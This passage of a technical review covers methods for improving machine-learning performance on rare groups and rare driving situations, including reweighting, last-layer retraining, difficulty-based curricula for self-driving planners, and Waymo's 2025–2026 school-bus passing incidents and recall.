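Their comparison also shows that much of the apparent benefit of reweighting depends on how well researchers tuned the model without it. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and selected the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Ordinary training then reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 63.7% and 47.8% in an earlier, narrower search by Sagawa and colleagues.

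### Retraining only the last layer

A network's earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer computes a weighted sum of these features for each class. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network on all the data in the ordinary way. They then keep the earlier layers fixed and replace the last layer with a new one, fitted by logistic regression on a small set with the same number of examples from each group. A penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the results.

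Retraining on held-out images from the validation set raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Reusing training images worked much less well, probably because the network already fits them, so their features make the exceptions look easier to classify than new ones are.

If changing only the last layer is enough, the earlier layers must already have learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images of birds on a plain grey background. A network trained on images in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on normal test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. Even when the background matched every time in training, with no exceptions to learn from, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. Most of the harm in Waterbirds therefore comes from the weight the last layer gives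 the background rather than from a failure to learn what the birds look like.

In the same experiment, a network trained only on grey backgrounds still had a worst-group accuracy of 75.2% on normal images, even though it could not have learned to associate water with waterbirds. Some of the errors attributed to that misleading cue may therefore be due to unfamiliar or distracting backgrounds.

Retraining the last layer also has limits. In another experiment, the top half of each image showed an easy digit and the bottom half a car or a truck, and during training the digit always matched the right answer. A new last layer could not recover the vehicle well from the network's features. It could when the digit matched the right answer 99% of the time, or when the bottom half was easier to recognise.

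ImageNet networks show a similar limit. When an image's texture and shape conflict, they often classify it by texture, and an ordinary network used shape in only 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised that share to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

### What the remedies cost on average

The table compares average and worst-group accuracy. The figures for ordinary training, balanced sampling and group DRO come from the same search by Sagawa and colleagues. The subsampling figure for Waterbirds comes from Idrissi and colleagues, who did not report average accuracy. The subsampling figures for CelebA come from *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. The figures for last-layer retraining come from Kirichenko and colleagues. Differences of a few points between studies may be due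 to tuning.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Balanced sampling | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Subsampling | not reported | 89.1% | 88.9% | 84.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |

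All the remedies lower average accuracy when the mix of groups is the same as in training, so ordinary training would make fewer errors in total on deployment images with that mix. On Waterbirds, group DRO raises accuracy on the worst group by 27.7 points and lowers average accuracy by 3.5. It would make fewer errors than ordinary training if waterbirds on land made up more than about 12% of the images instead of 1.2%, and the other groups kept their proportions relative to one another. For blond men in CelebA, the corresponding share is about 5% instead of 0.9%. This calculation assumes that the smallest group is also the worst one for both methods. If group DRO does better on the smallest group than on its worst, the required shares are lower. A developer who wants a minimum standard for every group may accept lower average accuracy even when the mix stays the same.

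### The need for group labels

Group DRO, balanced sampling and subsampling need a group label for every training image, which in Waterbirds means the background as well as the kind of bird. Last-layer retraining needs these labels only for the small balanced set.

Just Train Twice, a method by Liu and colleagues, needs no group labels for training. It trains one network briefly, then trains a second with extra copies of the images the first got wrong, on the assumption that most of these are exceptions to the misleading cue. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, it did about as well as well-tuned ordinary training on Waterbirds (85.6% compared with 85.5%). On CelebA its average was lower (75.6% compared with 79.7%), though its results there varied a lot between runs.

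Group labels matter even more for choosing between trained models. When Idrissi and colleagues selected settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, every method lost between 10 and 24 points on the worst group, averaged over four benchmarks. A method that trains without group labels may therefore still need them to get good results.

Group DRO can help even when the group labels are imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO then reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty. A developer would still have to suspect a cue related to gender to choose a substitute label like lipstick.

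### When the small group has only eight examples

The smallest group in CelebA, blond men, is a small share of the data but still has 1,387 training images. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested the remedies with far fewer. One of their versions of CelebA had 800 training images, eight of them of blond men, and 200 validation images, two of them of blond men. The network was not pretrained on ImageNet. Its worst-group accuracy was 40.6% at first, 41.8% after last-layer retraining and 43.0% after group DRO. With only 165 blond men in the test set, these changes are too small to distinguish from chance.

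The comparison put both methods at a disadvantage. To treat all methods equally, Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on 32 images that the network had already seen, which they say probably made the method less effective. They also applied group DRO to a network that had already learned the misleading cue, instead of using it from the start. The validation set had only two blond men, so accuracy on them could be only 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes it very hard to choose good settings.

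Two other methods did much better. One penalises the network for reacting to the direction in its features that corresponds to gender, and it raised worst-group accuracy to 66.1%. That direction can be estimated from non-blond people, who include plenty of men and women, so the method can use information that reweighting ignores. The other method alters training images until the network changes its answer. If a second network, the teacher, still assigns the original label to an altered image, the method adds that image to the training data with that label. This gave 67.9%, but the teacher was trained on balanced data, which added information that the other methods did not have.

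Group DRO can help even when a group has only eight training examples. In a version of a dataset of tissue images from two hospitals, where two groups had eight training images each, it raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 53.9%. Delzer and Bender also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering maps that show which parts of an image influenced the network. This worked on some datasets, but for blond hair the clusters were too poor to use.

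### When balance matters

Balancing groups may also be unnecessary. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) retrained networks on datasets of fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on old patients whether it was retrained only on images of old patients or on none. A skin-image model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it was retrained without any from that source. Neither a group's earlier share of the data nor the model's earlier performance on that group reliably predicted how much the group's new share would matter.

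A better predictor was how differently the network represented the groups among cases with the same right answer. Alloula and colleagues measured this by the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two groups' features have identical distributions and 1 if they do not overlap. If the distance is at most ε for each answer and only the last layer changes, a group's accuracy can differ between two training mixes by at most 2ε plus the difference in overall accuracy between the mixes. With ε = 0.05 and equal overall accuracy, the mix can change a group's accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

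The bound is loose, but measured sensitivity rose with the distance in all the real datasets. The pattern also held when whole networks were retrained. In two large radiology models, balancing by gender or ethnicity had little effect, while balancing by imaging procedure or view improved accuracy by about 3 points. Alloula and colleagues did not test Waterbirds or CelebA. Backgrounds strongly influence networks trained on Waterbirds, which suggests that these networks represent the same kind of bird differently on land and on water. If so, balance could matter there under the theory.

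### Larger models and better data

Most of these experiments used networks that are small by current standards. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. These models learned from images and captions, mostly from the web. They can classify an image without training on CelebA by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair".

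Larger models tended to have higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA, with a rank correlation of 0.48, but larger models are often also trained on better data. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was 0.56 points lower on average, and lower in 16 of 26 comparisons. On ImageNet, the larger model was better in 25 of 26. On UrbanCars, a harder benchmark in which both the background and a nearby object mislead the model, larger models scored 4.2 points lower on average, though the results varied widely.

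The training data made a more consistent difference. Models trained on more images did better on both benchmarks, and carefully filtered datasets generally gave better results than unfiltered ones. Models trained on one filtered dataset of five billion images averaged 86.2% accuracy on the worst CelebA group, not far below the 88.9% that group DRO reached with group labels. The two figures come from different kinds of model, so they are only roughly comparable, but broader, cleaner data may achieve much of what reweighting does, even without group labels.

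## Self-driving planners: training more on difficult drives

A planner is the part of a self-driving system that decides where the car should go next, given the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. Many planners learn by imitating recordings of good drivers. These recordings contain few emergencies, so the planner has little chance to learn how to handle them. They also contain few mistakes. This is a problem for planners, though not for image classifiers or clinical risk models, because a planner's decisions affect its later inputs, so its errors shift its deployment distribution away from the recordings.

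### How small errors compound

Suppose a planner has learned to keep to its lane from recordings of drivers who always stayed near the middle. If the car drifts half a metre to one side, it is in a position that rarely appears in those recordings. The planner's next steering decision is therefore less reliable, and the car may drift further.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive, and let ε be the probability that the planner decides differently from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert meets. Let J be the total cost of a drive, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

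J(planner) ≤ J(expert) + T²·ε

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that mistake can affect. Once the planner has left the expert's situations, ε no longer describes its performance, and in the worst case every remaining step has the maximum cost. At five decisions a second, a 20-second drive has 100 decisions. With ε at 0.1%, the average extra cost per drive would be at most 0.1 if each mistake affected only one step, but the bound allows up to 10.

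Errors can grow this fast. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence, using each output to predict the next. If its error rate is 1% when the previous output is right, it makes an average of about 0.5 mistakes in 10 steps and 29 in 100.

The damage is smaller when mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose the planner has an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches itself, and a single mistake adds at most u to the cost of the drive if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost is then at most u·T·ε. On a wide, empty road u may be small, but on a mountain road it could be as large as T.

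Ross and colleagues developed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to lower the error rate in the situations that the planner's own driving leads to. The planner first learns from expert drives. It then drives by itself, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation it reaches. The planner trains on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats.

They tested this in a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space. When the controller learned only from a human expert's laps, more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the controller almost never fell off after five rounds of training and never did after fifteen. Giving some of the expert's laps more weight would hardly have helped, since they contained no recoveries to learn from.

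Using DAgger on public roads would mean letting an unfinished planner make mistakes in traffic. A safer method is to perturb the recordings, for instance by moving the recorded car slightly off its path and adding a route back for the planner to learn. ChauffeurNet, a 2019 driving model, used perturbed scenarios, as Guillen-Perez (2025) notes in *Mining the Long Tail*. With this method, however, the planner learns to recover only from the kinds of error the developer thought to add.

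### Waymo's difficulty scores

A planner can also practise in simulation, where its own decisions affect what happens next. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) used such a planner at the robotaxi company Waymo in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*. They trained it with both ordinary imitation and MGAIL, a method in which a second network learns to tell the planner's simulated drives from the expert's, and the planner learns to make them indistinguishable. MGAIL already reduces compounding errors, so the experiment mainly addresses the shortage of difficult situations.

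The training data came from more than 14,000 hours of driving by Waymo's fleet, cut into over 5 million ten-second segments. In about half of a random sample of segments, only the recording car was moving. In another quarter, other road users were moving but not necessarily close enough to affect the car.

To find difficult segments to oversample, Bronstein and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from a summary of a recorded segment alone, whether a planner would cause a collision or near miss. The training examples came from Waymo's routine tests, in which unfinished planners drive recorded segments in simulation. A planner had caused a collision or near miss in 5,600 of the examples and had not in the other 80,000. The examples covered several planners in different areas, so the network's score should reflect how difficult the situation is and not the weaknesses of one planner.

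Failures were so rare that the team had discarded all but a tiny fraction of the successful simulations. The scores therefore greatly overstate the probability of failure, for the same reason as in the balanced clinical models. The overstatement does not affect the order of the segments, which the team sorted into ten equal-sized buckets. The average score was 0.013 in the easiest bucket and 0.573 in the hardest.

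They compared three ways of sampling from the buckets:

- Training only on the hardest bucket.
- Sampling evenly over difficulty, with each bucket weighted by the range of scores it covers. The hardest bucket covers scores from 0.407 to 0.939, so it supplied about 57% of the examples, and the easiest supplied about 2%.
- Following a schedule that starts with equal weights and moves towards weights proportional to each bucket's average score.

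In the schedule, a bucket with average score d has the following weight after t training steps:

w(t) = (1 − d)·0.999975ᵗ + d

At the start, every bucket has a weight of 1 and supplies 10% of the examples. The hardest bucket's share rises to about 17% after 50,000 steps, 26% after 100,000 and 34% after 200,000, when training ends. The easiest bucket's share falls to about 7%, 4% and 1% at the same points.

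The weights for even sampling and for the schedule depend on the values of the scores as well as their order. Keeping a different number of successful simulations would have changed the scores and therefore the training mix. These mixes are reasonable choices, but the theory does not imply that they are the right ones.

### What the Waymo planner gained and lost

The team trained each version ten times from different random starting points and tested it on 20,000 segments drawn at random from ordinary driving. A segment counts as a failure if the planner leaves its route, collides or drives off the road. Progress is the distance the planner covers along the route, relative to the expert's.

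| Training data | Left the route | Collided | Drove off the road | Any failure | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1.38% | 1.46% | 0.73% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random tenth | 1.34% | 1.50% | 0.67% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest tenth | 1.14% | 4.15% | 0.98% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest tenth | 1.33% | 1.23% | 0.74% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| A tenth, even over difficulty | 1.35% | 1.17% | 0.75% | 3.07% | 80.7% |
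| A tenth, on the schedule | 1.19% | 1.25% | 0.74% | 2.92% | 80.5% |

A random tenth of the data worked as well as all of it, so most of the ordinary driving didn't improve the planner. Sampling evenly across difficulty levels reduced collisions by a fifth compared with training on everything, even though the test had the natural mix of easy and hard segments. This saves data but not necessarily computing time, because every version trained for the same number of steps.

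Training only on the hardest tenth also reduced collisions. But on easy segments, this planner did no better than one trained on a random tenth, or did worse, and it was especially prone to leaving its route or the road. It also made less progress, perhaps because difficult segments contain more braking and waiting. Sampling evenly across difficulty levels led to similar problems on easy segments. Training on only the hardest 1% was too extreme, with an overall failure rate of 3.66%.

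The schedule had the lowest failure rate in the table because it reduced both collisions and departures from the route. Bronstein and colleagues attribute this to training on the whole range of driving at first and concentrating on difficult segments later. The schedule had more collisions than the other two skewed versions on the most difficult segments but did well on the easy ones.

The order may matter less than this explanation suggests. A planner trained on the hardest and easiest tenths together, with no schedule, had a failure rate of 2.94%, close to the schedule's 2.92%, although it used twice as much data. The difference between the schedule's rate and the 3.07% for even sampling is also small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that oversampling difficult segments reduces collisions is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of oversampling them.

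The team also tried adjusting the training mix based on the planner's loss. Every 1,000 steps, they set each bucket's weight to e^(γ·L), where L is the bucket's average recent loss and γ controls how strongly the mix responds. With γ = 1, the hardest bucket soon supplied at least 75% of the examples. Collisions fell to 1.06% and the overall failure rate to 2.88%. Another adaptive version had an overall failure rate of 2.83%, but the full comparison included 23 versions, so luck probably contributed to the lowest figure.

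When the team used importance weights to restore the natural frequencies in the loss, the gain disappeared. With γ = 1, collisions rose from 1.06% to 1.99%, which is worse than training on all segments. With γ = 0.1 and a nearly even mix, they rose from 1.32% to 1.63%. This suggests that the planner improved because difficult segments counted for more in its objective, not just because it saw them more often. Noise may explain part of the result for γ = 1, since if the hardest bucket supplies 75% of the examples, the correction gives the other examples weights averaging 27 times those of the hardest bucket.

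In most of these tests, the other road users unrealistically repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does. In another test, on busier segments, some of the other vehicles could react. The planner trained evenly over difficulty still collided less often than the one trained on a random tenth (1.16% compared with 1.47%). But it covered only 75.5% of the expert's distance, compared with 84.6%, so driving less far may explain some of the difference in collisions.

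### Adding a reward for safety

Imitation gives a planner no direct information about how bad a collision is. A companion study, *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), combined imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The planner lost points when it came within a metre of another vehicle, and more points the closer it got. A similar penalty applied near the edge of the road. The planner learned the rest of normal driving by imitation.

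The two methods complement each other when the planner gets into situations that the recordings do not cover, because the expert's actions are little help there but the reward still applies. Lu and colleagues used the same difficulty model and over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. They counted only collisions and driving off the road as failures, so their failure rates are not comparable with those in the previous table.

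| Method | Training data | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (MGAIL) | All segments | 7.28% | 2.48% | 99.6% |
| Imitation (MGAIL) | Hardest tenth | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Imitation and reward | All segments | 3.72% | 3.35% | 95.3% |
| Imitation and reward | Hardest tenth | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

For planners trained on the hardest tenth of segments, adding the reward to imitation reduced failures on the hardest 1% by 38%. But across all segments, pure imitation failed less often. The planner with the reward also made much less progress, though a small extra reward for progress recovered some of it without a large loss of safety.

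Some failures of the planner trained with the reward may be artefacts of the simulation, because a vehicle repeating its recorded path doesn't brake when a real driver might. In a sample of 40 failures from each planner, such a vehicle ran into the planner's car in 15 cases with the reward and 6 with pure imitation.

Here too, making the training data harder eventually stopped helping. Training on the hardest 1% gave no better results than training on the hardest 10%, even when the test consisted of the hardest 1%. For imitation without simulated practice, the failure rate on that test was 7.66% after training on the hardest 1% and 5.79% after training on the hardest 10%. The smaller set probably contains too few examples to learn ordinary driving from.

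### Making difficult examples in simulation

Waymo could choose rare cases from millions of segments, but a developer with less data may have to create them. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019) designed a programming language, *Scenic*, for this purpose. A Scenic program describes a probability distribution over scenes, such as "a car, with another four to ten metres behind it and slightly to one side", and the developer can sample as many scenes from it as they want.

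Fremont and colleagues used it to train a car detector, which is part of a self-driving system's perception rather than its planner. The original training set had 5,000 images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, taken while the game's software drove. The detector had trouble when one car partly hid another, so they replaced a random 5% of the images with generated images of overlapping cars and repeated the training eight times. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a car, and recall is the share of cars that it finds.

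| Training set | Precision, hidden cars | Recall, hidden cars | Precision, original type | Recall, original type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 62.8% | 65.7% | 72.9% | 37.1% |
| 5% replaced | 68.9% | 67.3% | 73.1% | 37.0% |

Precision on the hard case rose by about six points, and performance on the original type of image did not change. The 250 replaced images were apparently redundant, and the detector had enough capacity to learn both kinds of scene.

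In a similar experiment with two-car scenes, recall on strongly overlapping cars rose from 82.1% to 86.9% when images of such cars made up 10% of the training set, to 89.7% at 20%, and to 90.1% at 30%. Most of the benefit came from the first hard examples, as one would expect if the problem was a lack of variety. Performance on general two-car scenes stayed about the same.

Another test shows that the added cases must be varied. The team found an image in which a detector mistook one car for three. When they tried to fix the error by replacing 10% of the training set with cropped, mirrored and blurred copies of that image, precision on a general test fell from 82.9% to 78.7%. They had identified the car's closeness to the camera as one cause of the error. When they instead used many different scenes with a car close to the camera, precision rose to 87.4% and recall fell slightly, from 92.7%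 to 91.6%.

These experiments used only synthetic images for training and testing, so they could not show whether simulated examples help on real roads. *RoboTron-Sim* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a planner. The real data, from the nuScenes collection, had 12% night scenes, 20% rain and 11% turns. The researchers added a larger simulated set with 41% night scenes, 52% rain and 54% turns, as well as 13 kinds of dangerous event, such as pedestrians stepping into the road.

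Mixing real and simulated data hardly helped an older planner, VAD, whose predicted paths in difficult real scenes came only about 1% closer to the human driver's. For a planner based on a multimodal language model, mixing reduced the distance from 1.03 to 0.91 metres. Xiao and colleagues then gave the model more information about each scene: whether it was real or simulated, which city it was in, and the position and properties of the cameras. With these changes, the distance in difficult scenes fell by 48% and predicted collisions by 46% compared with the baseline. Simulated data make up for a shortage of rain or darkness, but they look different from real data, and the model needs a way to tell them apart.

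### Extra weight for braking and pulling away

Developers can also leave the data as they are and change the loss. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) does this for a vision-language-action model, which uses a language model to predict the car's path for the next five seconds from camera images, the car's motion and its route. Hard braking occurs in about 1.5% of the recorded frames and pulling away from a standstill in about 2.8%, so neither has much influence on the average loss.

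The weights depend on what the human driver did in the following five seconds. A frame gets extra weight for braking if any of these is true:

- the car slows by more than 1.5 m/s² for at least half a second,
- it slows by more than 3 m/s² at any moment, or
- it is moving at first and then loses over 30% of its speed.

Similar rules give extra weight to frames in which the car pulls away from a standstill, accelerates at more than 2.5 m/s² or speeds up by more than 2 m/s. Rarer events get larger weights. If several braking rules apply to a frame, only the largest weight counts, and the same is true of the acceleration rules. The frame's final weight is its braking weight times its acceleration weight, capped at 15.

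Applying these weights directly would increase the total loss, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate. Sudhakar and colleagues therefore divide all weights by their average. Suppose that 95 ordinary frames have a weight of 1 and five rare frames have a weight of 10. The average is 1.45, so the ordinary frames' weights fall to about 0.69 and the rare frames' weights become about 6.9. The five rare frames then have 34% of the total weight instead of 5%.

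Weights carry no information about why the driver braked, so the full method also trains the model to predict the state of the traffic light and the position of the stop line. The car's existing perception software provides the correct answers. The table gives the results near traffic lights and stop lines. Overshoot means the predicted path crosses the stop line at a red light when the human driver stayed behind it. A needless stop means the predicted speed falls below 1 m/s at a green light when the human driver kept going.

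| Version | Overshoot at red | Needless stops at green | Speed error at stop line | Average path error after 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.3% | 3.2% | 0.816 m/s | 0.274 m |
| Weights only | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.264 m |
| Traffic-light task only | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.773 m/s | 0.255 m |
| Both | 6.8% | 3.9% | 0.712 m/s | 0.247 m |

The full method made the planner more cautious. The planner crossed the stop line at red lights less often, but it also stopped more often at green lights. The two rates are measured on different sets of frames, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a net effect. A developer would have to decide how many needless stops to accept for each overshoot avoided.

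The traffic-light task alone achieved the same lower overshoot rate, so the weights can't be credited with it. That task also accounts for the increase in needless stops, which was slightly larger without the weights. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that the extra weight on pulling away may have limited the increase, but they give no margins of error, and a difference of 0.1 points could easily be due to chance. The clearest sign that the weights help is that path error fell when they were added, both with and without the traffic-light task. It fell by a similar amount away from traffic lights, so emphasising rare manoeuvres did not visibly worsen other driving.

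These tests compare predicted paths with recorded ones. The planner never has to deal with the results of its own decisions, so the tests cannot reveal compounding errors. The rules also depend only on changes in speed. A swerve gets no extra weight unless the car also brakes or accelerates, and a stop for a school bus counts the same as any other stop.

### Choosing which moments are important

Waymo's scores, Scenic's programs and the braking rules define a difficult case in different ways. Guillen-Perez compared three more definitions in the same set-up, using over 100,000 recorded scenarios from a public Waymo dataset. The planners learned through offline reinforcement learning, which uses recordings and a reward without trying new actions.

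One definition of difficulty used hand-written signs of danger, such as sudden braking, converging vehicles or a nearby kerb. Another used disagreement between five simpler planners, each trained on a different 80% of the data. The last used the rarity of the human driver's action, so that an emergency stop scored higher than driving straight on. Each score could be used to sample either single moments or whole scenarios more often. The table gives the collision rates on 1,000 difficult test scenarios.

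| What gets extra weight | Weighting single moments | Weighting whole scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of danger | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Disagreement between planners | 5.5% | 8.5% |
| Rare actions by the driver | 6.5% | 9.0% |

Without extra weights, the planner's collision rate was 16.0%, or 14.0% with an added imitation loss. The 14.0% rate is probably the fairer comparison, since the weighted planners seem to have used that loss too. All six weighted planners had lower collision rates than both unweighted ones, and weighting single moments gave fewer collisions each time. With 1,000 test scenarios, the difference between 5.5% and 6.5% is too small to tell which of the two measures is better.

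Guillen-Perez concludes that giving extra weight to single moments improves quick reactions and giving it to whole scenarios improves longer-term planning. The evidence for the claim about planning is mixed. When the weights were based on signs of danger, the planner drove 40.7 metres on average with scenarios weighted and 27.5 metres with moments weighted. But weighting moments gave slightly more progress when the weights were based on disagreement, and it led to more successful drives with all three measures.

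These gains are much larger than Waymo's, but the planner without weights was also much weaker and the test scenarios were difficult. The study does not show how much the weighting hurts performance on easy drives, where Waymo's planners got worse. Disagreement also misses situations in which all five planners confidently make the same mistake.

### Curricula that follow the planner's progress

A fixed difficulty score becomes outdated as the planner improves, so an automatic curriculum continually updates the training mix. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, August 2026) tested such curricula in GPUDrive, a simulator that runs hundreds of traffic scenarios at once. One planner controls all the vehicles in a scenario and learns from rewards over billions of steps. The usual method is to pick scenarios uniformly at random.

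Their curricula score each scenario after the planner has driven it, and then repeat high-scoring scenarios more often. Scenarios that have not come up for a long time also get a higher chance, because their scores may be out of date. One of the scores is

p·(1 − p)

where p is the share of vehicles that reach their goals. It is highest, at 0.25, when half of them succeed. It falls to about 0.01 when 99% succeed and to zero when none do. Waymo's difficulty model gives its highest scores to segments in which failure is most likely, whereas this score avoids scenarios from which the planner cannot yet learn anything. It also has a bias towards quiet roads. If one vehicle fails, the score is 0.25 in a scenario with two vehicles but only 0.0475 in one with twenty.

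Other scores estimated how far the planner was from the best possible reward, or how much its driving differed from the recorded human driving. With 1,000 training scenarios, planners trained with the curricula reached a 99% success rate on new scenarios up to a billion steps sooner than with uniform sampling, a 77% reduction in training time. With 10,000 scenarios, the best curricula needed over 55% fewer steps, and with 80,000, the score p·(1 − p) needed 72% fewer. No score was best at every scale. A simple rule that favoured dense traffic did just as well with 80,000 scenarios, but was less effective with 1,000.

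The main gain is faster training, since uniform sampling eventually reached the same success rate. A drive counts as successful if the vehicle reaches the goal, even if it collides on the way. Koprulu and colleagues also tested a stricter version of p that counts only drives in which the vehicle doesn't collide or leave the road.

The team got the best results with a mild skew that spread the sampling over many scenarios, more widely than earlier work on curricula had. One reason is that all vehicles share a planner. When it improves, the vehicles take different paths and create new conflicts for one another, so a list of the most useful scenarios quickly goes out of date.

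The curricula also made the planners' driving less realistic in one respect. Planners trained with uniform sampling matched human use of the road more closely, although those trained with curricula ended up closer to the recorded positions. Even the curricula that favoured scenarios with unrealistic driving did not correct this, because the planners were still rewarded only for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and not for driving like people.

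## Robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025–2026: a rare failure in service

In 2025, Waymo's robotaxis began to make a rare but serious error by driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, while a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the driver's side of the bus. Waymo updated the software within two months of the first known case, but more incidents followed. More than a year later, federal investigators were still looking for the causes.

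### The first incidents and the software update

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel came out of a side street in Atlanta, to the right of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on October 17. NHTSA wrote in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

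The school district in Austin, Texas, had already recorded several illegal passes with cameras on its buses. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo, the district counted 19 since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after November 5, when Waymo had written to reassure the district. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school. Waymo did not agree, School Transportation News reported in *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The head of NHTSA's defects office then emailed Waymo to ask whether it had fixed the software and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

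Waymo installed an update between November 5 and November 17, so some of the last five cars may not have had it yet. On December 10 it filed a recall, which is a formal declaration of a safety defect and its remedy, for 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so they did not have to go back to a workshop. Waymo reported that the defect had caused no collisions.

### What Waymo gave as the cause

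Waymo explained the defect in its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. These features had not caused the problem before. But a software release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as an obstacle to the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way. The corrective update gives staying stopped for a school bus priority over clearing the road.

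The cause stated in the filing is a conflict between two goals, which a change in another part of the software exposed. Training more on difficult segments, as in Waymo's planner experiments, might not have prevented the failure. Prediction software often learns from recorded driving, so a shortage of stopped school buses in the recordings could have contributed, but the filing does not mention training data, and no public document establishes that such a shortage played a role.

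There may also have been more than one cause. Waymo linked this defect to 12 citations for events between September 25 and November 14, so those citations do not cover at least seven of the 19 passes in Austin.

### Incidents after the update

In early December the Austin district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for tests. According to School Transportation News, Waymo brought two cars and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers. A Waymo spokesperson confirmed to The Independent that the company and the district had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions", and said that Waymo's performance had improved. These reports do not show whether Waymo used the data to train its models, test them or adjust rules by hand.

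The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described another incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus on the other side of the road. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars from a distance. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally during the same stop, and nobody crashed.

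This failure differs from the one in the recall because the software had stopped the car and flagged the right question, but a person gave the wrong answer. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not determine the probable cause. Two days after this incident, another Waymo car passed a bus on a route for children with special needs.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the defect. NHTSA wrote that "a majority of the incidents occurred after the November 17, 2025 remedy date", and that it would assess the remedy and identify the causes of the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that schools in Atlanta recorded six violations. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's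 *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

The update did not end the incidents, but we cannot tell from the word "majority" whether they became less frequent. The defective release was in wide use for only about two months before the update, and the period after it is much longer. If there had been 20 incidents in 10 school weeks before the update and 30 in 30 school weeks after it, most would have come afterwards even though the weekly rate had halved. The fleet also grew, and publicity may have led people to report more incidents.

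Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is compatible with NHTSA's finding if most of the later incidents happened in the winter.

### How the average can be good anyway

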